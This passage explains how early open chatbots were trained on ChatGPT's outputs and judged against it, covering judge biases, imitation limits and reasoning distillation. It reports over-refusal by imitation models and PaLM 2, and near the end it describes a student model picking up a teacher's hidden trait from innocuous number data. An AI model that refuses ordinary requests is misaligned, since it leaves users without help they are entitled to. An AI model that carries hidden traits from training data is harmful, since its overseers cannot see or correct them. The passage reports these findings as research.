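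Wang, Ivison and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with text-davinci-003's. The model trained on Alpaca's data won 22% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's answers to the same questions won 63%, and the one trained on ShareGPT won 71%. Replacing Alpaca's answers therefore closed most of the gap with ShareGPT, even though the questions were still machine-written. Part of the difference may come from GPT-4's tendency to rate longer, more varied answers higher.

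Free data also saved fairly little money. If LMSYS's first dataset really had 40 times as much text as Alpaca's, it contained about 175 million tokens. Generating that much text with gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost about $350, or several times that for long conversations, because the API charges for the earlier messages again at every turn. A university could have afforded that, but it could not have bought a large set of real users' questions from OpenAI.

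### Whose permission did the developers have?

Alpaca's data raised few privacy questions, because a model had written nearly all of it and it contained no users' private conversations. OpenAI did have grounds to object, because its terms forbade using the outputs to build competing models.

ShareGPT users' consent was also doubtful. The extension offered "permanent links to ChatGPT conversations with your friends". People who clicked the button agreed to make a conversation public, but it is hard to argue that they also agreed to let strangers train a chatbot on it. LMSYS and the Koala team both made their demos subject to ShareGPT's privacy practices, Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms, and asked people to report possible violations. LMSYS said that it had no plans to release its dataset, without giving a reason. However, someone uploaded a reconstructed copy to Hugging Face, and Wang, Ivison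 and colleagues used it.

LMSYS soon opened Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, and required visitors to accept terms that allowed it to release their conversations. But people may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give this reason for collecting conversations from publicly shared links instead, and they gathered 142,808 of them. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, which reduces the harm to users but does not settle whether they consented.

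Google was accused of using ShareGPT too. At the end of March 2023, the news site The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, an AI engineer at Google, had warned senior managers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, that the team behind the company's chatbot Bard was training it on ChatGPT's answers. Devlin believed that the team "appeared to be relying heavily" on ShareGPT, according to a passage quoted in 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies*. He then left for OpenAI. According to the same report, Google stopped using the data after his warning.

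Google denied the accusation. Its spokesman Chris Pappas told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used such data, Pappas only referred back to that statement, according to BGR. The denial is in the present tense, so it does not contradict The Information's account that Google had used the data and then stopped. Neither side published evidence that would settle the question.

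## How did the developers measure their models against ChatGPT?

Each team tested its chatbot by having a judge compare answers. A request to write an apology email has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice exam, so the judge has to read two emails and pick the better one. Each team chose its own questions and judges. Alpaca's developers did not compare it with ChatGPT.

### Alpaca against its teacher

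Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, the model that had generated Alpaca's training data. They used the test questions from the self-instruct project, which cover everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. The five student authors read pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times, which surprised them.

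It looks like a dead heat, but 179 comparisons are too few to establish one. If a model's true win rate is p, the rate measured over n comparisons has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/179) ≈ 0.037

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so Alpaca's win rate was 50%, plus or minus about 7 points. Alpaca could therefore have been a little better than its teacher model or clearly worse.

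That margin accounts only for chance. The judges were five students from one university, a narrow sample of users, and they had built one of the two models, though they could not see the models' names. Every test was a single question with no follow-up. The questions also suited Alpaca, because they came from the same project as the seed tasks for its training data. LMSYS also objected that good chatbots could all answer these questions well, which made it hard for people to tell the chatbots apart.

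Several of Alpaca's developers soon ran a larger test, reported in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They combined 805 instructions from five test sets and paid crowd workers to compare the models' answers. Alpaca was behind text-davinci-003, winning 40.7% of the time with a standard error of 1.7 points. Plain LLaMA won only 6.5%, so the $600 spent on Alpaca had closed most of the gap between LLaMA and text-davinci-003.

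ChatGPT had a win rate of 52.9% in that test, and one of the team's experimental 7-billion-parameter models had a win rate of 55.1%. Dubois and colleagues did not conclude that their model was better than ChatGPT, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters and their crowd workers liked long answers.

### Vicuna's "90%"

LMSYS used GPT-4 as the judge, 16 days after OpenAI released it. GPT-4 also wrote the 80 questions, which fell into eight categories such as role play, coding and rough estimation. For each question, LMSYS put two chatbots' answers into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, then added up the scores.

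| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The announcement's title credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality". This figure is Vicuna's total score divided by ChatGPT's (638 to 693, or an average of 8.0 to 8.7), not the share of tasks that Vicuna could do. By the same arithmetic, plain LLaMA, with 513 points, had 74% of ChatGPT's quality, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA on more than 90% of the questions. Such ratios make large differences look small because even a poor answer earns several points.

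Vicuna compares less favorably on a count of questions. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of them.

The scores were also inconsistent. Vicuna's answers received 704 points when graded alongside Alpaca's, but 638 when graded alongside ChatGPT's. The answers were presumably the same both times, yet the totals differ by 66 points, more than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

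LMSYS acknowledged the weakness of the test. A note to the title called it a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" that needed more rigorous follow-up, and the post warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Other developers were less careful. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* complained that announcements often boasted of how many times a new model had beaten ChatGPT without mentioning that GPT-4 had been the judge.

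### Koala's two sets of questions

Geng and colleagues asked the roughly 100 crowd workers who compared the two versions of Koala to also compare the main version with Alpaca and ChatGPT. The workers judged answers to the same two sets of 180 questions: Alpaca's test questions and the real users' queries. The team had dropped any query that closely matched Koala's training data.

On Alpaca's questions, the workers found Koala and Alpaca about equal. On the real users' queries, they preferred Koala in nearly half of the comparisons and rated it at least as good in 70%. Geng and colleagues were not very surprised, because Alpaca's questions resembled Alpaca's training data and the real queries were closer to Koala's. They argued that the real queries better reflected how people use an assistant. Their argument is reasonable, but the difference between the two sets of results also means that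 a team could improve its model's results considerably by choosing the questions.

The team reported that Koala tied with or beat ChatGPT in over half of the cases. This counts every tie in Koala's favour, as LMSYS's 45% did for Vicuna. The claim would still be true if the crowd workers had preferred ChatGPT in 45% of cases, Koala in 20%, and neither in 35%. The team also excluded coding questions because the workers could not judge them reliably. Coding was one of the subjects in which Vicuna later trailed ChatGPT.

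### What sways a model judge

LMSYS's method spread because it was cheap. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of judging 80 pairs of answers at $2 with GPT-4 and $30 with one person paid about the US minimum wage.

"Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators" also reports a rerun of Vicuna's test with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first, but on only 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position. GPT-4 could therefore be trusted to notice a large difference in quality, but the claim in Vicuna's title depended on the small difference between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

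Zheng and colleagues, who included most of Vicuna's developers, found the same bias when they showed GPT-4 two answers by GPT-3.5 to the same question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases, and usually favoured the first answer in the rest. To correct for this, they asked twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Hugging Face instead told GPT-4 about its bias, and GPT-4 began to favour the second answer. Some later models have the same problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions.

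Models that judge answers can also favor longer ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded copy before the original. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

Detail misled GPT-4 more easily than repetition did. One of Hugging Face's test questions asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, and a human writer answered "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph about two men in love with the same woman, but named the woman, Fermina Daza, as one of the men. GPT-4 gave Koala the best possible rating and called its answer more accurate.

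Across all 327 questions, GPT-4 ranked both Vicuna and Koala above the human writers. Hugging Face suspected "unintentional doping", meaning that a judge from OpenAI favours the style of models trained on text from OpenAI's models. Length could also explain the ranking, since half of the human answers were 42 tokens or shorter. OpenAssistant, a chatbot trained on volunteers' writing, also ranked slightly above the human writers.

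Zheng and colleagues had looked for this kind of bias, but their limited data could not settle the question. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people judged them, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) provides stronger evidence of a marked self-preference in GPT-4. It also reports that model judges give higher ratings than people do to text the models find predictable, whoever wrote it, which probably explains the preference. Training on ChatGPT's answers should make a student model's text more predictable to a related judge.

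Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested directly whether a model favors students trained on its own answers. They trained one copy of a base model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on answers from Google's Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers judge the two students against each other. If GPT-4o picked its own student 60% of the time and Gemini picked that student 40% of the time, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above the average of the two. In the experiment this excess averaged 24% with one base model and 28% with another. It almost vanished when GPT-4o was paired with a LLaMA model instead of Gemini. The smallest students benefited most, perhaps because they learn little from a teacher beyond surface features such as format.

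This bias probably gave Vicuna little advantage over ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's own text would have been at least as familiar to GPT-4. It casts more doubt on Vicuna's near-tie with Google's Bard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own work.

GPT-4 was weakest at marking mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten problems, each with the answers in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer, sometimes to a problem it could solve by itself. The failures fell to three when they had it solve each problem first and compare the answers against its solution.

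They still defended GPT-4 as a judge. Leaving out ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But those figures include pairs of very unequal models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA, and agreement fell to about 70% when the models were close in quality. Agreement was lower still for Vicuna and ChatGPT when three researchers on Wang, Li and colleagues' team judged the 80 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 53% of the time. The average researcher matched it 72% of the time, though each researcher's own vote counted towards the majority.

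### The Arena's human votes

LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. As Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe it, a visitor puts any question to two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better answer, and only then sees their names. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The ratings R of models A and B predict how often A will win:

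P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against a model with the same rating, and 64% of the time against one rated 100 points lower. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser loses points, with larger changes when the result is unexpected.

The table gives the ratings from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), based on 42,000 votes, and the win rates they predict against GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The last column shows the average score that GPT-4 gave each model on MT-bench, a harder set of 80 two-part questions that LMSYS's researchers wrote.

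| Model | Arena rating | Predicted win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo | MT-bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1227 | 64% | 8.99 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1130 | – | 7.94 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 40% | 6.39 |
| Koala-13B | 992 | 31% | 5.35 |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 24% | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-13B | 826 | 15% | 2.61 |

Vicuna was therefore the best of the three copies and would have won about 40% of matches against ChatGPT's model. That is close to the 45% in LMSYS's original test, which was a better guide than the 92% ratio of scores. On MT-bench's harder questions, that ratio falls to 80%. Alpaca did much worse than its launch test might suggest, although the Arena used a version nearly twice the size of the one Stanford had tested and matched it against a different opponent.

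LMSYS was rating its own model here, but voters could not see the models' names, which left little room for favouritism. The voters' tastes are a bigger concern. Vicuna ranked above Google's PaLM 2, partly because PaLM 2 often refused to answer, and LMSYS admitted in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) that casual users penalise a refusal more than a subtle mistake. In direct comparisons between the two models, PaLM 2 won 53% of the time. A rating also does not measure absolute quality. Stanford CRFM pointed out in *HELM Instruct* (2024) that a high-rated model might invent facts in 1% of its answers or in 50%.

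LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) reported that visitors also asked many easy questions, on which Vicuna could match even GPT-4. MT-bench separated the models more clearly. Against the other models in Zheng and colleagues' study, Vicuna won 48% of comparisons in the humanities, close to GPT-3.5's 54%, but only 18% in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 won 64%. Follow-up questions, which Alpaca's launch test had left out, also widened the gap. From the first part of a question to the second, GPT-3.5-turbo's average score fell from 8.1 to 7.8, Vicuna's from 6.8 to 6.0, and Koala's from 6.1 to 4.6.

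## What did the models learn from ChatGPT, and what did they not?

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, shared a memo inside the company. He argued that if a model that cost a few hundred dollars to train was nearly as good as ChatGPT, OpenAI and Google would soon have little to sell. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as its author. The "moat" in the title is an advantage that protects a business from its competitors.

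Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Because LoRA made improvements cheap and developers could stack them, he expected small models to overtake large ones that were slow and costly to retrain. He judged the best small models "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was as good. His evidence included Vicuna's test with GPT-4 as the judge, a method he called suspect, and Koala's comparison by crowd workers. Both tests measured which answers a judge liked. Patel and Ahmad added a note disagreeing with the memo.

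Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from Meta's LLaMA, so "the base language model is still a key bottleneck". He did not expect Alpaca to change the competition between AI companies. If he was right, cheap copies of ChatGPT could improve only as fast as developers released better base models.

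### The Berkeley test

Gudibande and colleagues tested the memo's premise in May 2023. Seven of the eight researchers had worked on Koala, so they were also checking their own earlier work. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text. They varied the data and the base model separately, so they could see which of the two limited the copies' performance.

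Their main dataset was broad, combining about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, and 10,000 exchanges between Discord users and ChatGPT bots.

In the human test, 71 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which surprised the researchers. However, adding more training text soon stopped improving the ratings.

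The team then gave the same models tests with known answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; Natural Questions, short factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia; and HumanEval, programming problems. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2024), an expanded version of the study, added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On all four tests, training on more ChatGPT text left accuracy flat or lowered it, while using a larger base model raised it.

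Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and a small sample of its answers could not make up the difference. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation dataset contained. The researchers argued that a developer starting from such a model would need an imitation dataset closer to that size to match ChatGPT in all areas.

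### Broad and targeted imitation

The researchers also tried copying one skill at a time. For Natural Questions, they took ten questions from its validation set, such as one asking the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They showed ChatGPT five of these at random and asked for more like them, repeating this until they had 6,000. For summarisation, they had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and the ROUGE-1 score for summaries of news articles, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

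| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the plain 13-billion-parameter model scored 11 points below ChatGPT. Training on a broad set of ChatGPT outputs widened the gap to 16 points, while training on the 6,000 targeted examples cut it to 4. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific behaviour from ChatGPT is much easier than matching ChatGPT in general.

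The targeted examples probably did not teach LLaMA many new facts, since six thousand answers cover a tiny part of Wikipedia and can have included few of the facts in the test. LLaMA more likely learned to reply with only a name or a date. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, so shorter replies could raise the score without any new knowledge. The same effect may explain part of the fall after broad training, which had trained the model to write conversational paragraphs. The researchers attributed the fall to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. The drop from 20 to 15 therefore does not prove that the model lost a quarter of its facts.

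Summarisation is a partial exception to the study's main finding. On this task, broad imitation closed 37% of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, compared with 40% for targeted training. But summarising requires little outside knowledge, because the facts are in the article.

### Why the raters were impressed

Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and their best copy of it how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. Both answers gave an overview, then a numbered list of differences, then a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the copy's was just as confident in tone but completely wrong. For instance, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

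To measure this resemblance, the researchers compared the 13-billion-parameter model's answers with ChatGPT's as the amount of training text increased. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question to estimate the highest similarity a model could be expected to reach.

| Measure | Plain LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
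|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT outputs, the imitation model used lists almost exactly when ChatGPT did, closing 97% of the gap between them. It needed no more than 20 million tokens to learn ChatGPT's authoritative tone. But training on the same dataset made it worse at answering factual questions.

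The crowd workers were unlikely to notice the errors, because most were not experts and checking a technical answer takes time. As in Koala's test, the team had left out programming questions, one of the copies' weak subjects. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', though they favored ChatGPT somewhat more often.

The word "style" may understate the gain. Plain LLaMA often failed to do what the user asked, whereas the copies stayed on task. That may be most of what matters for an email or a story, where the user supplies the facts or needs none.

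### Copied refusals

The copies also learned some of ChatGPT's caution. OpenAI had paid for human labelling to train ChatGPT to avoid toxic text and refuse some requests. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models the opening words of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to provoke offensive continuations. The more ChatGPT text a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was. The copies therefore gained part of ChatGPT's behaviour without any labelling of their own.

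Wang, Ivison and colleagues found an even stronger effect with ToxiGen, a test that prompts models to produce hate speech about various groups. The plain 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced toxic text 83% of the time. Training on Alpaca's data reduced this to 58%, and training on ShareGPT to 2.5%. ChatGPT produced toxic text 28% of the time. The researchers suspected that models trained on its outputs had learned to refuse anything even moderately offensive, while ChatGPT balanced refusals against helpfulness.

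Models could also learn such caution from sources other than ChatGPT. The same LLaMA trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer-written data scored 5.2%. Alpaca's much weaker result also suggests that the choice of examples matters a good deal, since a dataset of short everyday tasks contains few requests that a chatbot should refuse.

### How far the Berkeley result reached

Gudibande and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, which may have included some of the test questions and inflated its scores. The team had also used only supervised training on ChatGPT's answers, while a developer could instead use ChatGPT's judgments for reinforcement learning. They had collected their data in simple ways, and choosing questions based on what the imitating model still got wrong might work better.

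"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reached a milder conclusion in its 2024 version. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise", while the 2024 abstract said that it was useful for following instructions and avoiding toxic text but fell short in many ways. Both versions recommended building better base models.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also argues that a company whose lead comes from a stronger base model has little to fear from imitation. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model on its own private data is much easier to copy, because a competitor can start from the same base. This only partly contradicts Sernau's memo. By that reasoning, he was wrong about OpenAI as long as the public base models were much weaker than OpenAI's.

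Another experiment that May raised the question of whether the copies had needed ChatGPT at all. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, none of them written by a chatbot. The researchers took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers generally preferred the resulting model to a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They rated its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's on 65% of prompts and GPT-4's on 43%.

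Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain this: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only teaches it what format to use when answering users. That fits Hashimoto's view. But they tested LIMA mainly by asking people which answers they preferred, the kind of test that had missed the Berkeley models' errors. Their results show that a thousand careful examples can teach a strong base model to write good answers, but not that more training could never add knowledge.

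Wang and colleagues obtained better results from ChatGPT's text than the Berkeley team had. They gave tests with known answers to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models they had trained on different datasets:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | MMLU | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
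| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| Worked solutions | People | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | – | 67.9 | 76.0 | 88.4 |

The gain on MMLU is probably weak evidence that the models learned knowledge from ChatGPT. FLAN V2, which contains no text from ChatGPT, raised the score slightly more. Wang and colleagues also gave no solved examples with the MMLU questions, whereas the Berkeley team put five in the prompt. Those examples show an untuned model how to answer, so fine-tuning has less room to raise its score.

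The difference in school mathematics is harder to explain, since both teams included solved examples in the prompt. The best single dataset for this skill contained step-by-step reasoning written by people. Training on it raised LLaMA's score from 14.5 to 40.0, closing over 40% of the gap with ChatGPT. Even a weak base model could therefore improve a lot at a specific skill if the training data included the reasoning as well as the answer.

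The base model still mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, OPT scored 13.5 in school mathematics, LLaMA 25.0, and its successor LLaMA-2 37.0. Meta had trained LLaMA-2 on twice as much text as LLaMA. Wang and colleagues agreed with the Berkeley team that none of these models came close to ChatGPT, but they thought imitation could bring large improvements if the data covered enough different skills.

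### Imitating worked reasoning

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers announced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had trained on step-by-step explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. By 2025, developers had much more reasoning to train on, because companies had begun to release reasoning models, which write out a long attempt at a problem, check it and often start again before they answer. The models trained on these outputs were also better, because the freely available base models had improved so much since LLaMA.

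Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that imitation could now work with very little data. They collected 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each one. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, could already solve, then selected 1,000 hard, varied ones from the rest. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

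Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. After training, it solved 15, while Gemini solved 18. The student's score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Thirty problems are a small test, but the student also improved on a different set of 500 mathematics problems, from 84.0% to 92.6%.

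The student can hardly have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 examples, especially since an automatic grader found only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain.

They could also improve the student without more training. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added "Wait". In one example, the student had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three. This trick raised the AIME score from 15 to 17. The extra time helped because the student already had the skill to find the mistake.

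*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports that a few examples from a stronger model can teach useful habits. The student models became more likely to try several approaches and to comment on their own progress. They outperformed models trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more data, fine-tuning several smaller models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model, R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Like the 2023 copies, these models were trained only on their teacher's text, though DeepSeek owned the teacher. The company also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether it could reach the same level without a teacher.

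| Model | AIME 2024 | 500 mathematics problems | PhD-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's text | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

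The larger student did better than the model without a teacher on every test and came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. This result is very different from the Berkeley team's, because a student could now get close to its teacher on difficult problems with correct answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

Imitation helps more in some experiments than in others. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares two similar experiments, by DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's average score was 71.55 with a teacher and 58.45 without, while Mistral's was 60.71 with a teacher and 58.91 without. A better reinforcement-learning run can apparently make up much of the difference.

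The older finding still holds in some areas for the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It easily beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in competition mathematics but scored 16 points lower in both science and programming. The science test requires a lot of specialist knowledge, and a model this small can store only a limited amount. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would overestimate the model, much as the crowd workers overestimated the copies in 2023.

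### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A higher score does not show whether a student model has learned to solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't settle this either. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis's supporters never precisely defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and that critics have exploited this imprecision.

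One practical definition depends on repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. A researcher can say that such a model could already solve the problem before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the chance per try from 1% to 60%, the model has become far more reliable without gaining a new ability in this sense. If the base model fails all 256 tries and the fine-tuned model succeeds, the fine-tuned model has probably learned something new.

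By this measure, a student can go beyond its base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the version that DeepSeek had trained on text generated by R1. The student solved more problems at every number of tries. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone beat their base models when each had one try, but fell behind them when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the teacher had passed on new patterns of reasoning.

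Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, thought the student had gained new knowledge instead, and designed an experiment to separate new knowledge from better reasoning. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 7,500 mathematics problems 256 times each and discarded every problem it never solved. A stronger Qwen model then wrote solutions to the rest, and the researchers trained the student on up to four correct ones per problem. The student could learn a better way of reasoning from these solutions, but presumably little new mathematics.

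The student's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given many tries. The student never solved 7 of the 18 hard problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on R1's 800,000 samples, missed only 2 of those 18. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 70.0% of problems at least once in 256 tries, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 tries.

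Kim and colleagues concluded that imitation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. They have good evidence that teaching a better way of reasoning made the student more reliable but no more capable. Their evidence that knowledge made the difference for DeepSeek's student is weaker, because that student also had a different teacher and at least 26 times as many examples, including harder ones. Any of these could explain why it could solve more problems. The difference on AIME was also only four problems out of 30, and the study covered only small models and mathematics.

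The *s1* experiment leaves the same question open. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the untrained student 64 times on each problem and took its most common answer, but this did not match the trained student's results. The untrained student may still have been able to find the correct answers, because an answer that appears only twice in 64 tries would usually lose the vote.

These studies narrow the Berkeley result but don't overturn it. Training on a small, general sample of a teacher's answers still mostly changes how a student responds. With a strong base model and worked solutions, the same method can make the student much better at using what it learned in pretraining. Very large datasets seem to add abilities that the base model lacked, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek's 800,000 long solutions were closer to the large, concentrated effort that Gudibande and colleagues had thought necessary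 than to the datasets hobbyists collected in 2023.

Imitation can also harm a student that is already good. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) repeated earlier experiments that had compared students only with one another, added the students' scores from before training, and found that most had become worse. In *ReJump* (2025), students explored and checked more than their base models but also overthought and forgot earlier steps more often. These changes can help in the Game of 24, where the player has to try many ways of combining four numbers to make 24, but they can lower scores on ordinary mathematics problems.

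### Copying by accident

A student may also learn things that nobody can see in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

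Researchers have seen student models pick up hidden traits from their teachers in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with small models from Alibaba and Google. But in Cloud and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher and student were versions of the same model. LLaMA and ChatGPT were different models, so the finding is poor evidence that Alpaca or Vicuna picked up hidden traits from OpenAI's models. It is more relevant to a company that trains new models on the output of its own earlier ones.

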